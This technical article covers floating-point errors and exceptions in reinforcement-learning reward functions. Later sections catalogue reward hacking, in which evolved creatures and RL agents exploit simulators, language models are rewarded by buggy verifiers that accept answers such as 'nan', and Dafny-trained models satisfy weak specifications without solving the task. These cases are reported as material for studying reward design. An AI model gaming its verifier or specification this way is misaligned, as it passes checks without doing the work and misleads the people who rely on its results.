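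Switching to a newer version of MuJoCo can also reduce precision. The standard engine comes only in double precision. MuJoCo's documentation for Warp describes a newer version that runs many simulations at once on a graphics processor, normally in single precision. When the cheetah is between 64 and 128 m from the start, rounding in five position updates can change its computed velocity by up to 7 × 10⁻¹³ m/s in double precision and 0.0004 m/s in single.

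Some hardware computes at a lower precision than the program's declared types indicate. NVIDIA's TF32 mode, for instance, stores single-precision matrices in full but shortens each number from 24 to 11 significant binary digits before multiplying. An analyzer that relies on the declared type would assume a unit roundoff 8,192 times too small for those inputs. A proof about a neural network reward therefore rests on an assumption about the setting that controls this mode, which is usually in a configuration file or a library default rather than the reward code.

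## A reaching reward analyzed line by line

HalfCheetah's reward divides only by a constant and has no threshold. A reward for moving a robot's hand to a target often divides by a distance, calls an exponential function and adds a bonus near the target. The function below is an invented example that does all three. All figures for it were derived by hand, not produced by a tool.

```python
def reward(p, g, v, a):          # hand, target, hand velocity, 7 motor commands
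    D = g - p                    # vector from hand to target
    d2 = np.sum(D * D)
    d = np.sqrt(d2)              # distance
    near = np.exp(-d2 / 0.0625)  # s = 0.25 m, so s*s = 0.0625
    approach = np.sum(v * D) / d # speed toward the target
    cost = 0.01 * np.sum(a * a)
    r = near + approach - cost
    if d < 0.05: r = r + 5.0     # bonus B
    return r
```

All inputs and arithmetic are in single precision. A hand resting within a millimetre of the target, with its motors off, receives a reward of about 6 per step, consisting of 1 for being near the target and a bonus of 5.

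Published rewards have similar parts. In *Meta-World* (2019), a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, the reward for closing a door gives up to 6 points as the door approaches its closed position and up to 3 for the position of the hand. Once the door is within 0.05 of its target, the reward is 10. Just outside that threshold it is between 6 and 9, so crossing it raises the reward by 1 to 4 points. BEHAVIOR's *reaching goal reward* gives 10 points when the hand is within 0.1 m of the goal.

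The door reward has no term for approach speed, but *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (Spraggett, 2023) used that term to train a small humanoid to walk to a goal. The published formula divides the vector to the goal by its length and multiplies the result by the robot's velocity. It doesn't guard against a length of zero, even though the robot's task is to reach the goal.

### Every possible exception

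Suppose first that the inputs can be any finite single-precision numbers. These are all the ways in which the function can raise an exception:

| Operation | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `g - p` | two coordinates differ by more than 3.4 × 10³⁸ | infinity |
| `np.sum(D * D)` | one difference above 1.8 × 10¹⁹, or all three above 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | `d` is infinite |
| `-d2 / 0.0625` | distance above 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | minus infinity, so `near` is 0 |
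| `np.sum(v * D)` | a product or the sum beyond 3.4 × 10³⁸ | infinity, or NaN if two products are infinite with opposite signs |
| `np.sum(v * D)` | a difference is infinite and the velocity on that axis is 0 | 0 times infinity, which is NaN |
| `… / d` | `d` and the sum are both infinite | NaN |
| `… / d` | hand exactly on the target | 0/0, which is NaN |
| `… / d` | all differences below 2.6 × 10⁻²³ but not all zero | their squares round to 0, so the result is infinity or NaN |
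| `… / d` | approach speed above 3.4 × 10³⁸ | infinity |
| `np.sum(a * a)` | one command above 1.8 × 10¹⁹, or all seven above 7 × 10¹⁸ | infinite cost |
| `near + approach - cost` | approach is plus infinity and cost is infinite | NaN |
| `near + approach - cost` | total below −3.4 × 10³⁸ | minus infinity |

The square root is always valid because a sum of squares can't be negative. The exponential can't overflow because its argument is never positive.

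Some of these exceptions are not visible in the result. If the target is 2 × 10¹⁹ m away and the hand moves at an ordinary speed, `d` is infinite and `near` is 0. The approach term is a finite number divided by infinity, which is also 0, so the function returns minus the action cost, which looks like a normal reward.

Now we add ranges. Each position coordinate is between −2 and 2 m, each velocity component between −5 and 5 m/s, and each motor command between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives:

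- `D`: −4 to 4 on each axis
- `d2`: 0 to 48, so `d` is between 0 and 6.93
- `near`: 0 to 1
- `np.sum(v * D)`: −60 to 60
- `cost`: 0 to 0.07

Nothing here comes close to overflowing. The only remaining alarm is for the division, since the range of `d` includes zero. This alarm is real, because a program that sets the target to the hand's current position at the start of an episode would get NaN on the first step. A hand is unlikely to hit the target exactly by chance, since a cube one millimetre wide contains around 4 × 10¹³ distinct single-precision positions when all the coordinates are between 0.25 and 0.5 m.

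Much wider ranges, with limits of 10¹⁸ on all inputs, would also rule out every overflow. The tighter ranges matter for bounding the roundoff error.

The door reward in *Meta-World* also divides by a distance, but it uses the distance at the start of the episode, so one check there would cover every step. Another *Meta-World* reward, for opening a door, contains log(d − 0.12), where d is a distance, multiplied by an indicator that is 0 whenever d is 0.12 or less. A programmer has to write this as a conditional, because computing the logarithm and then multiplying by 0 would still give NaN.

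### Repairing the division

The usual repair is to add a small constant to the denominator:

```python
approach = np.sum(v * D) / (d + 1e-6)
```

*HierKick* (2026), which trains a soccer robot, uses the same repair when it divides the robot's velocity by its speed. In our reward, the repair makes the approach term 0 when the hand is exactly on the target, and changes the term by only 0.002% at a distance of 5 cm.

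The denominator is now at least 10⁻⁶, so an interval analysis would report no exceptions. It would also bound the approach term by ±6 × 10⁷, which is 60/10⁻⁶. The term's true limit is the hand's greatest possible speed, √(5² + 5² + 5²), or about 8.7. The interval bound is much wider because it combines the numerator for a hand 4 m from the target on every axis with the denominator for a hand exactly on the target.

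This doesn't matter for overflow, but it makes a roundoff bound too large to be useful. Single-precision numbers near 6 × 10⁷ are 4 apart, so adding `near` to such a number could cause an error of 2. The analyzer would also multiply the error in `d` by up to 60/(10⁻⁶)², or 6 × 10¹³.

### Recovering the lost link

Splitting the input range into pieces tightens the interval bound only slowly. For a piece that includes *D* = 0 and extends a distance *h* along each axis, the bound is 15*h*/10⁻⁶. Reducing it to 15 requires an *h* of one micrometre, which takes 22 halvings of the 4 m range on each axis.

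Affine forms don't help much either. If *D*₀, the difference along the first axis, is 4ε₁, its square is 16ε₁², which the analyzer replaces with 8 + 8ε₂. It treats ε₂ as independent of ε₁, so it loses the link between *D*₀ and the distance.

A rewrite works better. If we put the small constant inside the square root, as √(*d*² + 10⁻¹²), the square of the first component of the direction vector becomes

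*D*₀² / (*D*₀² + (*D*₁² + *D*₂² + 10⁻¹²))

This has the form *a*/(*a* + *e*), which lies between 0 and 1 when *a* is not negative and *e* is positive. Astrée has had a rule for this form since 2025. AbsInt describes the rule for positive terms, but *D*₀² can also be zero. Each component of the direction is then between −1 and 1, and the approach term is between −15 and 15.

Getting from 15 to 8.7 requires one more fact, since a direction vector can't have all three components equal to 1. For any two vectors,

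|*v*|²|*D*|² − (*v*·*D*)² = (*v*₀*D*₁ − *v*₁*D*₀)² + (*v*₀*D*₂ − *v*₂*D*₀)² + (*v*₁*D*₂ − *v*₂*D*₁)²

The right side is never negative, so |*v*·*D*| is at most |*v*||*D*|, and dividing by the distance leaves at most |*v*|.

Real2Float is designed to find such arguments automatically. *Certified Roundoff Error Bounds Using Semidefinite Programming* describes how the tool replaces a quotient such as *x*/(1 + *x*) with a new variable *y* and the equation *y*(1 + *x*) = *x*, which keeps the link between *x* and *y*. The tool then proves bounds by writing expressions as sums of squares. It might therefore find the limit of 8.7, but its published results on formulas with division give reason for doubt. Its error bound on one turbine formula was about 1,000 times FPTaylor's, and it ran out of memory on the jet-engine formula.

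A programmer could also limit the approach term to ±9 in the code. This would never change a correct value, and it would give the analyzer a usable range for the additions that follow. It would not help with the error inside the division.

### Rounding error without the bonus

With the true limits in hand, we can bound the roundoff error of `r` before the bonus. The calculation treats the inputs as exact single-precision numbers and ignores second-order terms:

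1. Each difference in `D` has a relative error of at most *u*. Squaring doubles this and adds *u*, which makes 3*u*, and the two additions bring `d2` to 5*u*.
2. The square root halves that error and adds *u*, so `d` has an error of 3.5*u*. Adding 10⁻⁶ raises it to 4.5*u*.
3. Dividing by 0.0625 is exact. If the exponent is −*z*, its error changes `near` by at most 5*uz*e⁻ᶻ. Assuming the library's exponential is accurate to within one ulp adds 2*u*e⁻ᶻ. The total is largest at *z* = 0.6, where it is 2.7*u*.
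4. In `np.sum(v * D)`, each product passes through at most four roundings, including the one in `D`. After the division, these contribute at most 4 × 8.66*u*.
5. The error in the denominator and the division's own rounding contribute at most 5.5 × 8.66*u*.

| Source | Largest error |
|---|---|
| `near` | 2.7*u* |
| Sum of products in `approach` | 34.6*u* |
| Denominator and division in `approach` | 47.6*u* |
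| `cost` | 0.6*u* |
| Final addition and subtraction | 19.3*u* |
| Total | 105*u* |

This is about 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ in double. A less accurate exponential would make little difference, because each additional ulp of error adds at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ in single precision.

The closest published tool output is for the hartman3 benchmark, a sum of exponentials of weighted squared distances computed in double precision. *Certified Roundoff Error Bounds Using Semidefinite Programming* reports FPTaylor bounds of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ with the standard rounding model and 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ with the finer one. The largest error in ten million random runs was 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵. These results suggest that FPTaylor could handle `near` easily, but the benchmark doesn't test the approach term.

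The error bound of 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ assumes exact inputs. That benchmark study instead treated inputs as real numbers that the program must first round. If a simulator computes positions in double precision and converts them to single, each coordinate can be off by 6 × 10⁻⁸ m, and the vector from hand to target can be off by 2 × 10⁻⁷ m. When the hand is very close to the target, this is enough to put it on the wrong side and reverse the sign of the approach term, which raises the error bound to about 1.8.

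Raising the constant in the denominator from 1 µm to 1 mm lowers the bound on this error to about 0.0018, but makes the approach term 2% too small at a distance of 5 cm. Computing the difference in double precision before converting it to single avoids most of the problem without changing the reward.

### The bonus dominates the error

The test `d < 0.05` is unstable in the sense explained in the Fluctuat section. Near 5 cm, the error in `d` is at most about 10⁻⁸ m, so the program can take the wrong branch only within about 10 nm of the threshold, but the reward is then wrong by the whole bonus.

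One such input has the hand at the origin and the target at (0.03, 0.04, 0). Single precision stores 0.03 and 0.04 as slightly smaller numbers. The exact distance for these stored values is 0.0499999989, which is below 0.05, so the hand earns the bonus in exact arithmetic. The program's rounded distance is exactly the number it stores for 0.05, so the test is false. With the hand at rest and its motors off, the exact reward is 5.96, but the program returns 0.96.

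The worst-case error of the whole reward is therefore about *B* = 5, roughly 800,000 times the bound without the bonus. Double precision would make the affected zone much narrower but wouldn't reduce the worst-case error.

Published results for two small programs show the same pattern. The first returns 0.1*x* if *x*² − *x* is positive and *x*² + 2 otherwise, so its two branches differ by 2.9 at *x* = 1. The second uses a distance test much like ours, returning *xy* if *x*² + *y*² is at most 4 and 0 otherwise.

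| Program | Largest jump | Largest error seen | Rosa and Real2Float | Fluctuat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.9 | 2.90 | 2.91 | 102 |
| Second | 2 | 2.00 | 2.01 | 49.1 |

Rosa's and Real2Float's bounds are almost exactly the size of the jump, so better analysis can't make them much smaller. Fluctuat's bounds are far too large, at least with its default settings.

To get a small bound, the programmer has to change the reward. For example, the bonus could fall steadily from 5 to 0 as the distance grows from 5 to 6 cm. Its slope would then be 500 points per metre, so an error of about 10⁻⁸ m in the distance would change the bonus by only about 6 × 10⁻⁶. The total error bound for the reward would be below 2 × 10⁻⁵. The drawback is that the agent would earn part of the bonus for stopping short of the original threshold.

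### Why clipping is not enough

Many programmers would skip this analysis and limit the final reward instead, which takes one line of code. *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025) also caps a reward for ball speed at 6.0 so that the agent can't exploit it by producing excessive speeds.

Clipping does limit infinities and very large numbers. But consider this common way of writing it in Python:

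```python
r = max(-10.0, min(10.0, r))
```

If `r` is NaN, the result is +10, the highest possible reward. As Sweeney (2021) explains on Python's bug tracker, `min` favours its first argument, as the built-in `max` does, so it returns 10, which `max` then keeps. With the original division, a hand exactly on the target would earn 10 instead of the intended 6. If a simulation produced NaN positions, the agent would earn 10 at every step until the episode ended.

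The order of the arguments changes the result:

| Code | Result if `r` is NaN |
|---|---|
| Python: `max(-10.0, min(10.0, r))` | +10 |
| Python: `max(-10.0, min(r, 10.0))` | −10 |
| Python: `max(min(r, 10.0), -10.0)` | NaN |
| NumPy: `np.clip(r, -10.0, 10.0)` | NaN |
| C: `fmax(-10.0, fmin(10.0, r))` | +10 |
| C: `fmin(10.0, fmax(-10.0, r))` | −10 |

There are eight ways to combine `min` and `max` into this limit in Python. When the input is NaN, three return +10, three return −10 and two return NaN. All eight give the same answer for every ordinary number, so only tests that include NaN can reveal the difference.

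In C, only the order of the two functions matters. Under the 2008 version of IEEE 754, minimum and maximum operations ignore a NaN in either position, as a contributor points out in *Minmax function alongside min and max*, a thread on Python's discussion forum. According to NumPy's manual, `np.clip` is equivalent to applying `maximum` and then `minimum`, both of which pass NaN on. Passing NaN on is the safest result in the table because a later check can still find it.

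Python doesn't specify how `min` and `max` handle NaN either. Hettinger (2011), in *Min/max not symmetric in presence of NaN*, rejected a bug report about it on the grounds that the two functions guarantee nothing for values without a complete ordering.

The same problem occurs outside reward code. Gilot and colleagues describe a function from GitHub that shortens a vector if its length exceeds a given limit. If the limit is NaN, the comparison is false and the function returns the vector at full length. Stainless's default check on comparisons reports this. Gilot and colleagues also mention that NumPy's `max` once had a bug that made it return an arbitrary number for arrays containing NaN.

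### When a finiteness check is enough

An explicit check before the clipping solves the problem directly:

```python
if not np.isfinite(r):
    r = -10.0
    end_episode = True
```

For this reward, the check catches every NaN. A NaN in any of the four inputs reaches `near`, `approach` or `cost`, and addition and subtraction pass it on to `r`. The conditional can't remove the NaN because it only adds or skips the bonus. A reward with a term such as `max(0, force - limit)` would need an earlier check, because that term can return 0 when `force` is NaN.

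The check misses an infinite distance because the resulting reward looks ordinary. In practice, a simulated hand won't be 10¹⁹ m from its target unless the simulation has already failed. Testing the positions as well as the reward catches this case.

The check replaces a NaN reward with −10 and ends the episode, so an agent could gain by triggering a NaN if it would otherwise lose more than 10 points over the remaining steps. This can happen even if −10 is worse than any ordinary step. In this reward, ordinary steps never score below −8.8. In a task that subtracts 1 point per step until the hand arrives, an agent with 50 steps left would lose 10 points instead of 50 by triggering a NaN. Here the agent can't gain this way as long as it can keep the hand still with its motors off, because its reward then never falls below zero. If the motors have to hold the arm up, the penalty should exceed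 the total points lost by holding it up for the rest of the episode.

For a short training reward like this one, a finiteness check and a sensible replacement value are enough to handle exceptions, and they take far less work than a proof. A proof is more useful when the program has no acceptable replacement value, or when NaN can disappear inside a long calculation. Neither clipping nor a finiteness check reveals roundoff error or a wrongly awarded bonus, because these errors produce finite numbers.

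The two approaches can also be combined. If the program accepts a step only when every position, velocity and motor command is within its limits, the interval calculation above shows that the repaired reward raises no exception, so the check on `r` is unnecessary.

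## What the proofs say about whether a reward is correct

Suppose an analyzer raises no alarm for a reward function and reports a small roundoff bound, ε. Then, for every input in the stated range, the code returns a number within ε of the written formula's value, provided the machine performs the assumed arithmetic. But the designer's aim is for an agent that maximizes this number to do the task. The tools in the earlier sections establish only some of the conditions this requires.

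| Condition | What can establish it |
|---|---|
| Every input lies in the stated range | A run-time check, or a whole-program analysis such as Astrée's |
| Compiler, processor and libraries perform the assumed arithmetic | Strict compiler settings, and libraries of known accuracy |
| No operation raises an exception | Astrée, or Daisy for a single function |
| The result is within ε of the written formula | Fluctuat, Gappa, FPTaylor or Daisy |
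| The simulated state is close to the true solution of the equations of motion | A bound on method error, as for the string and the spring |
| The equations describe the physical situation | Experiments |
| Behaviour that scores well on the formula is what the designer wants | No proof |

Proving that a reward function raises no exceptions, or bounding its roundoff error, doesn't show that the formula matches the designer's intention. A reward function that always returns 0 raises no exceptions and has a roundoff bound of 0, but an agent can't learn anything from it.

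### From reward error to lost return

A roundoff bound limits how much rounding can harm a trained agent. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. Suppose the computed and exact rewards differ by at most ε, and the environment responds to actions the same way under either reward. Let *P* be the best policy under the exact reward, *Q* the best policy under the computed reward, and γ the discount factor.

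1. Any fixed policy visits the same states under both rewards, so its two returns differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which equals ε/(1 − γ).
2. The exact return of *Q* is therefore at least its computed return minus ε/(1 − γ).
3. The computed return of *Q* is at least that of *P*, because *Q* is the best policy under the computed reward.
4. The computed return of *P* is at least its exact return minus ε/(1 − γ).

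These steps show that *Q* loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) under the exact reward. No smaller bound holds in general, because if one action's exact reward is 2ε higher than another's but rounding makes them equal, the agent may choose the worse action at every step.

The argument is standard. A lemma in *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) covers any two reward functions in the same environment. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes the term 2ξ/(1 − γ) for a reward with random changes of up to ξ. *SF-DQN* (2024) derives a similar bound in two halves, each at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest difference between the rewards.

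The expression 2ε/(1 − γ) also appears in the first theorem of *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016), which covers transfer between tasks that share an environment but have different reward functions. In that theorem, however, ε is the error in an estimate of the whole future return. A reward error of ε can cause an error of ε/(1 − γ) in that estimate, so the theorem then gives a bound of 2ε/(1 − γ)². With a discount factor of 0.99, this is 100 times looser than the bound from the direct argument.

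For ε = 10⁻¹² and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is negligible beside returns of up to 100. In practice other errors will be larger. If the training code stores each reward in single precision, the error rises to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ and the limit on the loss to about 0.000012. Training also rarely finds the best policy. If it finds one whose computed return is within *m* of the best, the loss is at most *m* + 2ε/(1 − γ), and *m* will usually be far larger than the second term.

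A threshold in the reward can make the bound useless. In the reaching reward, ε is about as large as the bonus of 5, so the bound on the loss is 1,000. A hand that rests on the target from the start earns about 6 per step, or 600 in total. If no policy earns more, the guaranteed return is only −400, which is worse than the return of a hand that never moves and keeps its motors off. With the bonus that fades between 5 and 6 cm, ε is below 2 × 10⁻⁵, so the loss is at most 0.004.

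The true loss from the sudden bonus is probably tiny, because the program can take the wrong branch only within about 10 nm of the threshold. In step 1, we can therefore count the bonus error only while the hand is in that zone. If each of the two policies spends at most a millionth of its discounted time there, the limit falls to about 0.002. But that time share is hard to prove in advance, because where the hand goes depends on training.

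### When the simulated state is also wrong

The derivation assumes that a policy visits the same states under both rewards. This is true if we treat the floating-point simulator as the environment and ask only whether the reward code evaluates its formula accurately at the states the simulator produces, but not if we compare the agent's return with the return it would get in a simulator without rounding error or on a real robot.

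*Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (2015) gives a bound for two environments that differ in both rewards and dynamics. For each state, it sums the absolute differences between the two environments' next-state probabilities. This sum, *g*, is 0 if the dynamics agree and 2 if they have no possible next state in common. If no reward exceeds *R* in absolute value, the mismatch in dynamics adds γ*Rg*/(1 − γ) to the bound's reward error at every step.

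Rounding makes *g* equal to its maximum, 2. If one simulator puts a hand at exactly 1 m and the other puts it 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ m further, each gives probability 1 to a state that the other never reaches. With *R* = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound on the difference in return is then 19,800, although returns lie between −100 and 100 and so can't differ by more than 200. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) extends Barreto and colleagues' guarantee to tasks with different dynamics. Its mismatch term also has a maximum of 2, so the extended guarantee has the same weakness here.

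A useful bound has to measure how far apart the states are. Suppose moving the state by a distance *x* changes the reward by at most *Lx*. Suppose also that each simulation step, including the policy's reaction, multiplies an existing error in the state by at most *K* and adds at most *s*, as in Rosa's formula for loops. Summing the discounted effects gives a difference in return of at most

*L*·*s*·γ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ*K*))

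and the limit on the agent's loss is twice that. With *L* = 1, *s* = 10⁻¹⁵ and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 10⁻¹¹ if errors don't grow, and 10⁻⁹ if they grow by 1% per step. The formula requires γ*K* to be below 1, so it gives no bound once errors grow by more than about 1.01% per step. Contact between a robot and the floor can easily exceed that. A reward with a sudden bonus has no finite *L*, so the formula doesn't apply to it at all.

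### Creatures that exploited their simulators

Recorded exploits show which of the conditions tend to fail. Lehman and colleagues describe several from Karl Sims's 1994 work evolving simulated creatures made of connected blocks. Some that he bred to swim twitched small body parts very fast, which gave them free energy and pushed them through the water at impossible speeds.

The cause was method error. Sims's simulator used Euler's method, which computes the next position from the current speed and the next speed from the current force. For a mass on a spring that should vibrate *f* times a second, each time step of length *h* multiplies the energy by 1 + (2π*fh*)², although the true energy stays constant. With a step of 0.01 s, the energy grows by 0.4% per step at one vibration a second and by 39% at ten. Vibrating ten times as fast therefore adds about a hundred times as much free energy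 per step, which is consistent with the twitching.

If Kellison and Appel's spring program used Euler's method instead of the leapfrog scheme, the swing would grow by 63% over its 1,000 steps. An exception-freedom proof would not detect this growth as long as the numbers stayed finite. A roundoff bound could still be tiny, since the program would follow Euler's formulas accurately, but an attempt to prove that the method error is small would fail.

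Nick Cheney and colleagues met a similar problem with soft robots built from small cells. Their simulator chose its time step from the estimated requirement for a given number of cells. Evolution favoured robots with very few cells, which got a long time step. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the force that pushed them back out let the robots drift along by vibrating. A bound on method error normally assumes a maximum time step, so anyone trying to prove one would have had to work out how long the step could get, which would have meant examining the rule that made this behaviour possible.

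Sims's attempts to evolve walking failed instead because the formula rewarded the wrong thing. It scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. No numerical proof would have revealed this problem, because the simulator may have computed the fall perfectly. Sims fixed it by letting creatures settle before he began measuring.

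It can take several attempts to get a formula right. Peter Krcah first scored jumping by the greatest height of a creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures grew into tall towers that never moved. He then measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. This produced creatures shaped like a long pole with a heavy head, which toppled head first and swung their foot into the air. Some of them scored almost ten times as high as before. A roundoff bound would have been equally good for either formula, but it would not have shown whether the formula rewarded jumping.

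The carbon case is less clear. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point. Lehman and colleagues don't give the energy formula. If it divided by the distance between atoms, an analyzer would have warned of a division by zero. In a common type of model, the energy is a repulsive term minus an attractive one. Both become infinite at distance zero, and subtracting them gives NaN. But if the physicists' formula stayed finite at zero, an analyzer would have found nothing wrong. The physicists changed the model to keep atoms apart, and the search then found a low-energy arrangement that broke another physical law.

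### Later exploits

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collect 26 newer anecdotes from across machine learning. They distinguish exploits of a flawed reward from exploits of an environment that lacks some constraint, though they admit the boundary is fuzzy. The cases below are of the second kind. In the first three, two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in MuJoCo.

| Exploit | What made it possible | Would a numerical proof have raised an alarm? |
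|---|---|---|
| Hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever | The playing area had no edge | Possibly, because the computed range of positions would have been far larger than the designers expected |
| Seekers "surfed" over the hiders' walls on a box | Agents could push themselves along without touching the ground | No, because the engine applied the stated forces |
| Hiders pushed a ramp out through the corner of the playing area | Contact calculations let one object pass through another | Only a proof that solid objects stay apart, which none of the tools here provides for MuJoCo |
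| A humanoid slid along on its hips with its feet in the air | Researchers had removed the rule that ended a run after a fall | No |
| An agent in a learned copy of the game Doom kept monsters' fireballs from forming | The neural network that imitated the game was wrong in unfamiliar situations | No, because the network could compute its wrong predictions accurately |
| StarCraft units left the area the agents controlled, and the game's own AI won the battle for them | The program handed over control at the boundary | No |

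In the humanoid case, the researchers were looking for many different gaits and recorded the proportion of time each foot touched the ground. They had assumed that this value could not be near zero for both feet, until the robot managed it. An analyzer would have included zero in the range unless someone had specified a range that excluded it. If the code had divided by the contact time, the analyzer would have warned of a division by zero, which the researchers would probably have dismissed as a false alarm.

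### Rewards that read text

Many rewards for language models involve little arithmetic. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program called a verifier checks the model's answer to a problem and returns a reward. Most of its code finds the answer in the model's output, parses it and compares it with the correct one.

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote verifiers with deliberate but realistic bugs and tested them on generated answers. One accepted a mathematical solution if the first number in the text was correct. Another checked that a command to a software tool had the required fields but ignored their values. The faulty verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong answers in mathematics, 87% of the wrong tool commands and 56% of the wrong programs. Stricter versions accepted none of them.

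Ray then fixed the mathematics verifier one step at a time. At first it accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clear marker before the final answer cut this to 28, a check for contradictory answers made no difference, and stricter handling of numbers removed the rest. Only this last step concerned numbers, and it was needed because the verifier allowed too large a difference between two values. A roundoff bound would have helped to choose a sensible tolerance, but would not have helped with the other 72 errors.

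Exceptions can still matter in such code. Consider this check:

```python
x = float(answer)
if abs(x - correct) > 1e-6:
    return 0.0
return 1.0
```

Python's `float` converts the text `nan` to NaN. The comparison is then false, so a model that answers "nan" gets full marks on every question. The code performs no invalid operation, because the NaN comes from the model's answer. A proof for an ordinary range of numbers would not cover it, but Stainless's default check on comparisons would expose the problem.

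Ray also tested what happens when a search optimizes against a faulty verifier. In mathematics, a simple search that kept and varied high-scoring answers reached an average reward of 0.97, but the stricter verifier accepted only 15% of the answers. When the search used the stricter verifier as its reward, both figures were 76%. The search worked with prepared answer templates, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a language model would find the same bugs. Ray warns that the strict verifiers are only stand-ins for true correctness and that their zero error rates apply only to the generated cases.

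In the same study, math-verify, a widely used open-source checker, accepted all ten test answers that had the correct value in the text but not as a properly marked final answer. This is a bug only if the designer wants to reject such answers.

### Programs that met a specification without doing the task

Most problems in text verifiers lie outside arithmetic, so a possible alternative is to prove that a program meets a complete specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) trained language models with a reward based on such proofs. The models wrote programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove that a program meets its formal specification. A program earned 1 point if the proof succeeded and 0.1 if the program only compiled.

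The average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan then looked at some of the programs. One problem, about packing cowbells into boxes, had a specification that required only a result of at least zero, and the model's program returned 0. In another, the specification contained a function that computed the correct answer, and the model's program got the right answer by calling that function instead of solving the programming exercise.

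The reward code rejected programs that changed the specification or switched off verification, so these proofs were valid. The problem was that the specification Tan's models received differed from the one its writers had in mind. The same could happen when someone verifies a reward function with Stainless. If the specification requires the reward to be finite and between −10 and 15, a function that always returns 0 meets it.

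Tan then used a language model to filter out tasks with weak specifications, specifications that gave away the answer, and trivial tasks. In a new run on the remaining tasks, the average reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. We can't attribute the whole drop to earlier cheating, because the filter also removed the easiest problems and Tan had inspected only five held-out problems in detail. Later, a larger model that could revise its program after reading the verifier's error messages solved 31% of the remaining problems within four attempts.

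### The case for the proofs

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) begin their discussion of reward hacking in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with an agent that finds a buffer overflow in its reward function. A buffer overflow is a write past the end of an array, which could change a stored score. They suggest formally verifying parts of the system as one defence, although they don't expect this to catch every bug. For a reward function in C, an Astrée run without alarms would rule out this particular exploit.

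A proof is especially valuable when an optimizer searches for faults. The designers of the hide-and-seek environment enclosed the playing area, and the agents then found new exploits in the physics engine. The designers could fix only the exploits that agents had already found. A proof that holds for an enforced input range also covers agents that nobody has trained yet.

A failed proof can still be useful. If the carbon formula did divide by distance, the physicists could have removed the alarm only by stating a minimum distance between atoms, which was the assumption their model lacked. A designer can use such an alarm to find a state they forgot to consider, but not to decide what the reward should be.

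Proofs also leave fewer possible causes to check when a score looks too good. Feldt had to consider faults in both his evolutionary algorithm and the simulator before he traced the perfect scores of his aircraft arresters to bad arithmetic. If an analyzer had ruled out exceptions and proved a small roundoff bound, he could have started with the formula, the physics and the rest of the program's logic.

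It is hard to say how often this would help. None of the exploits described in this section clearly depended on rounding, and only the carbon atoms might have involved an exception. But the stories in both collections were chosen because they were surprising, and Lehman and colleagues printed 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. A NaN that stops a training run and takes an afternoon to fix would probably not have been included, so we can't use the collections to estimate how common such faults are.
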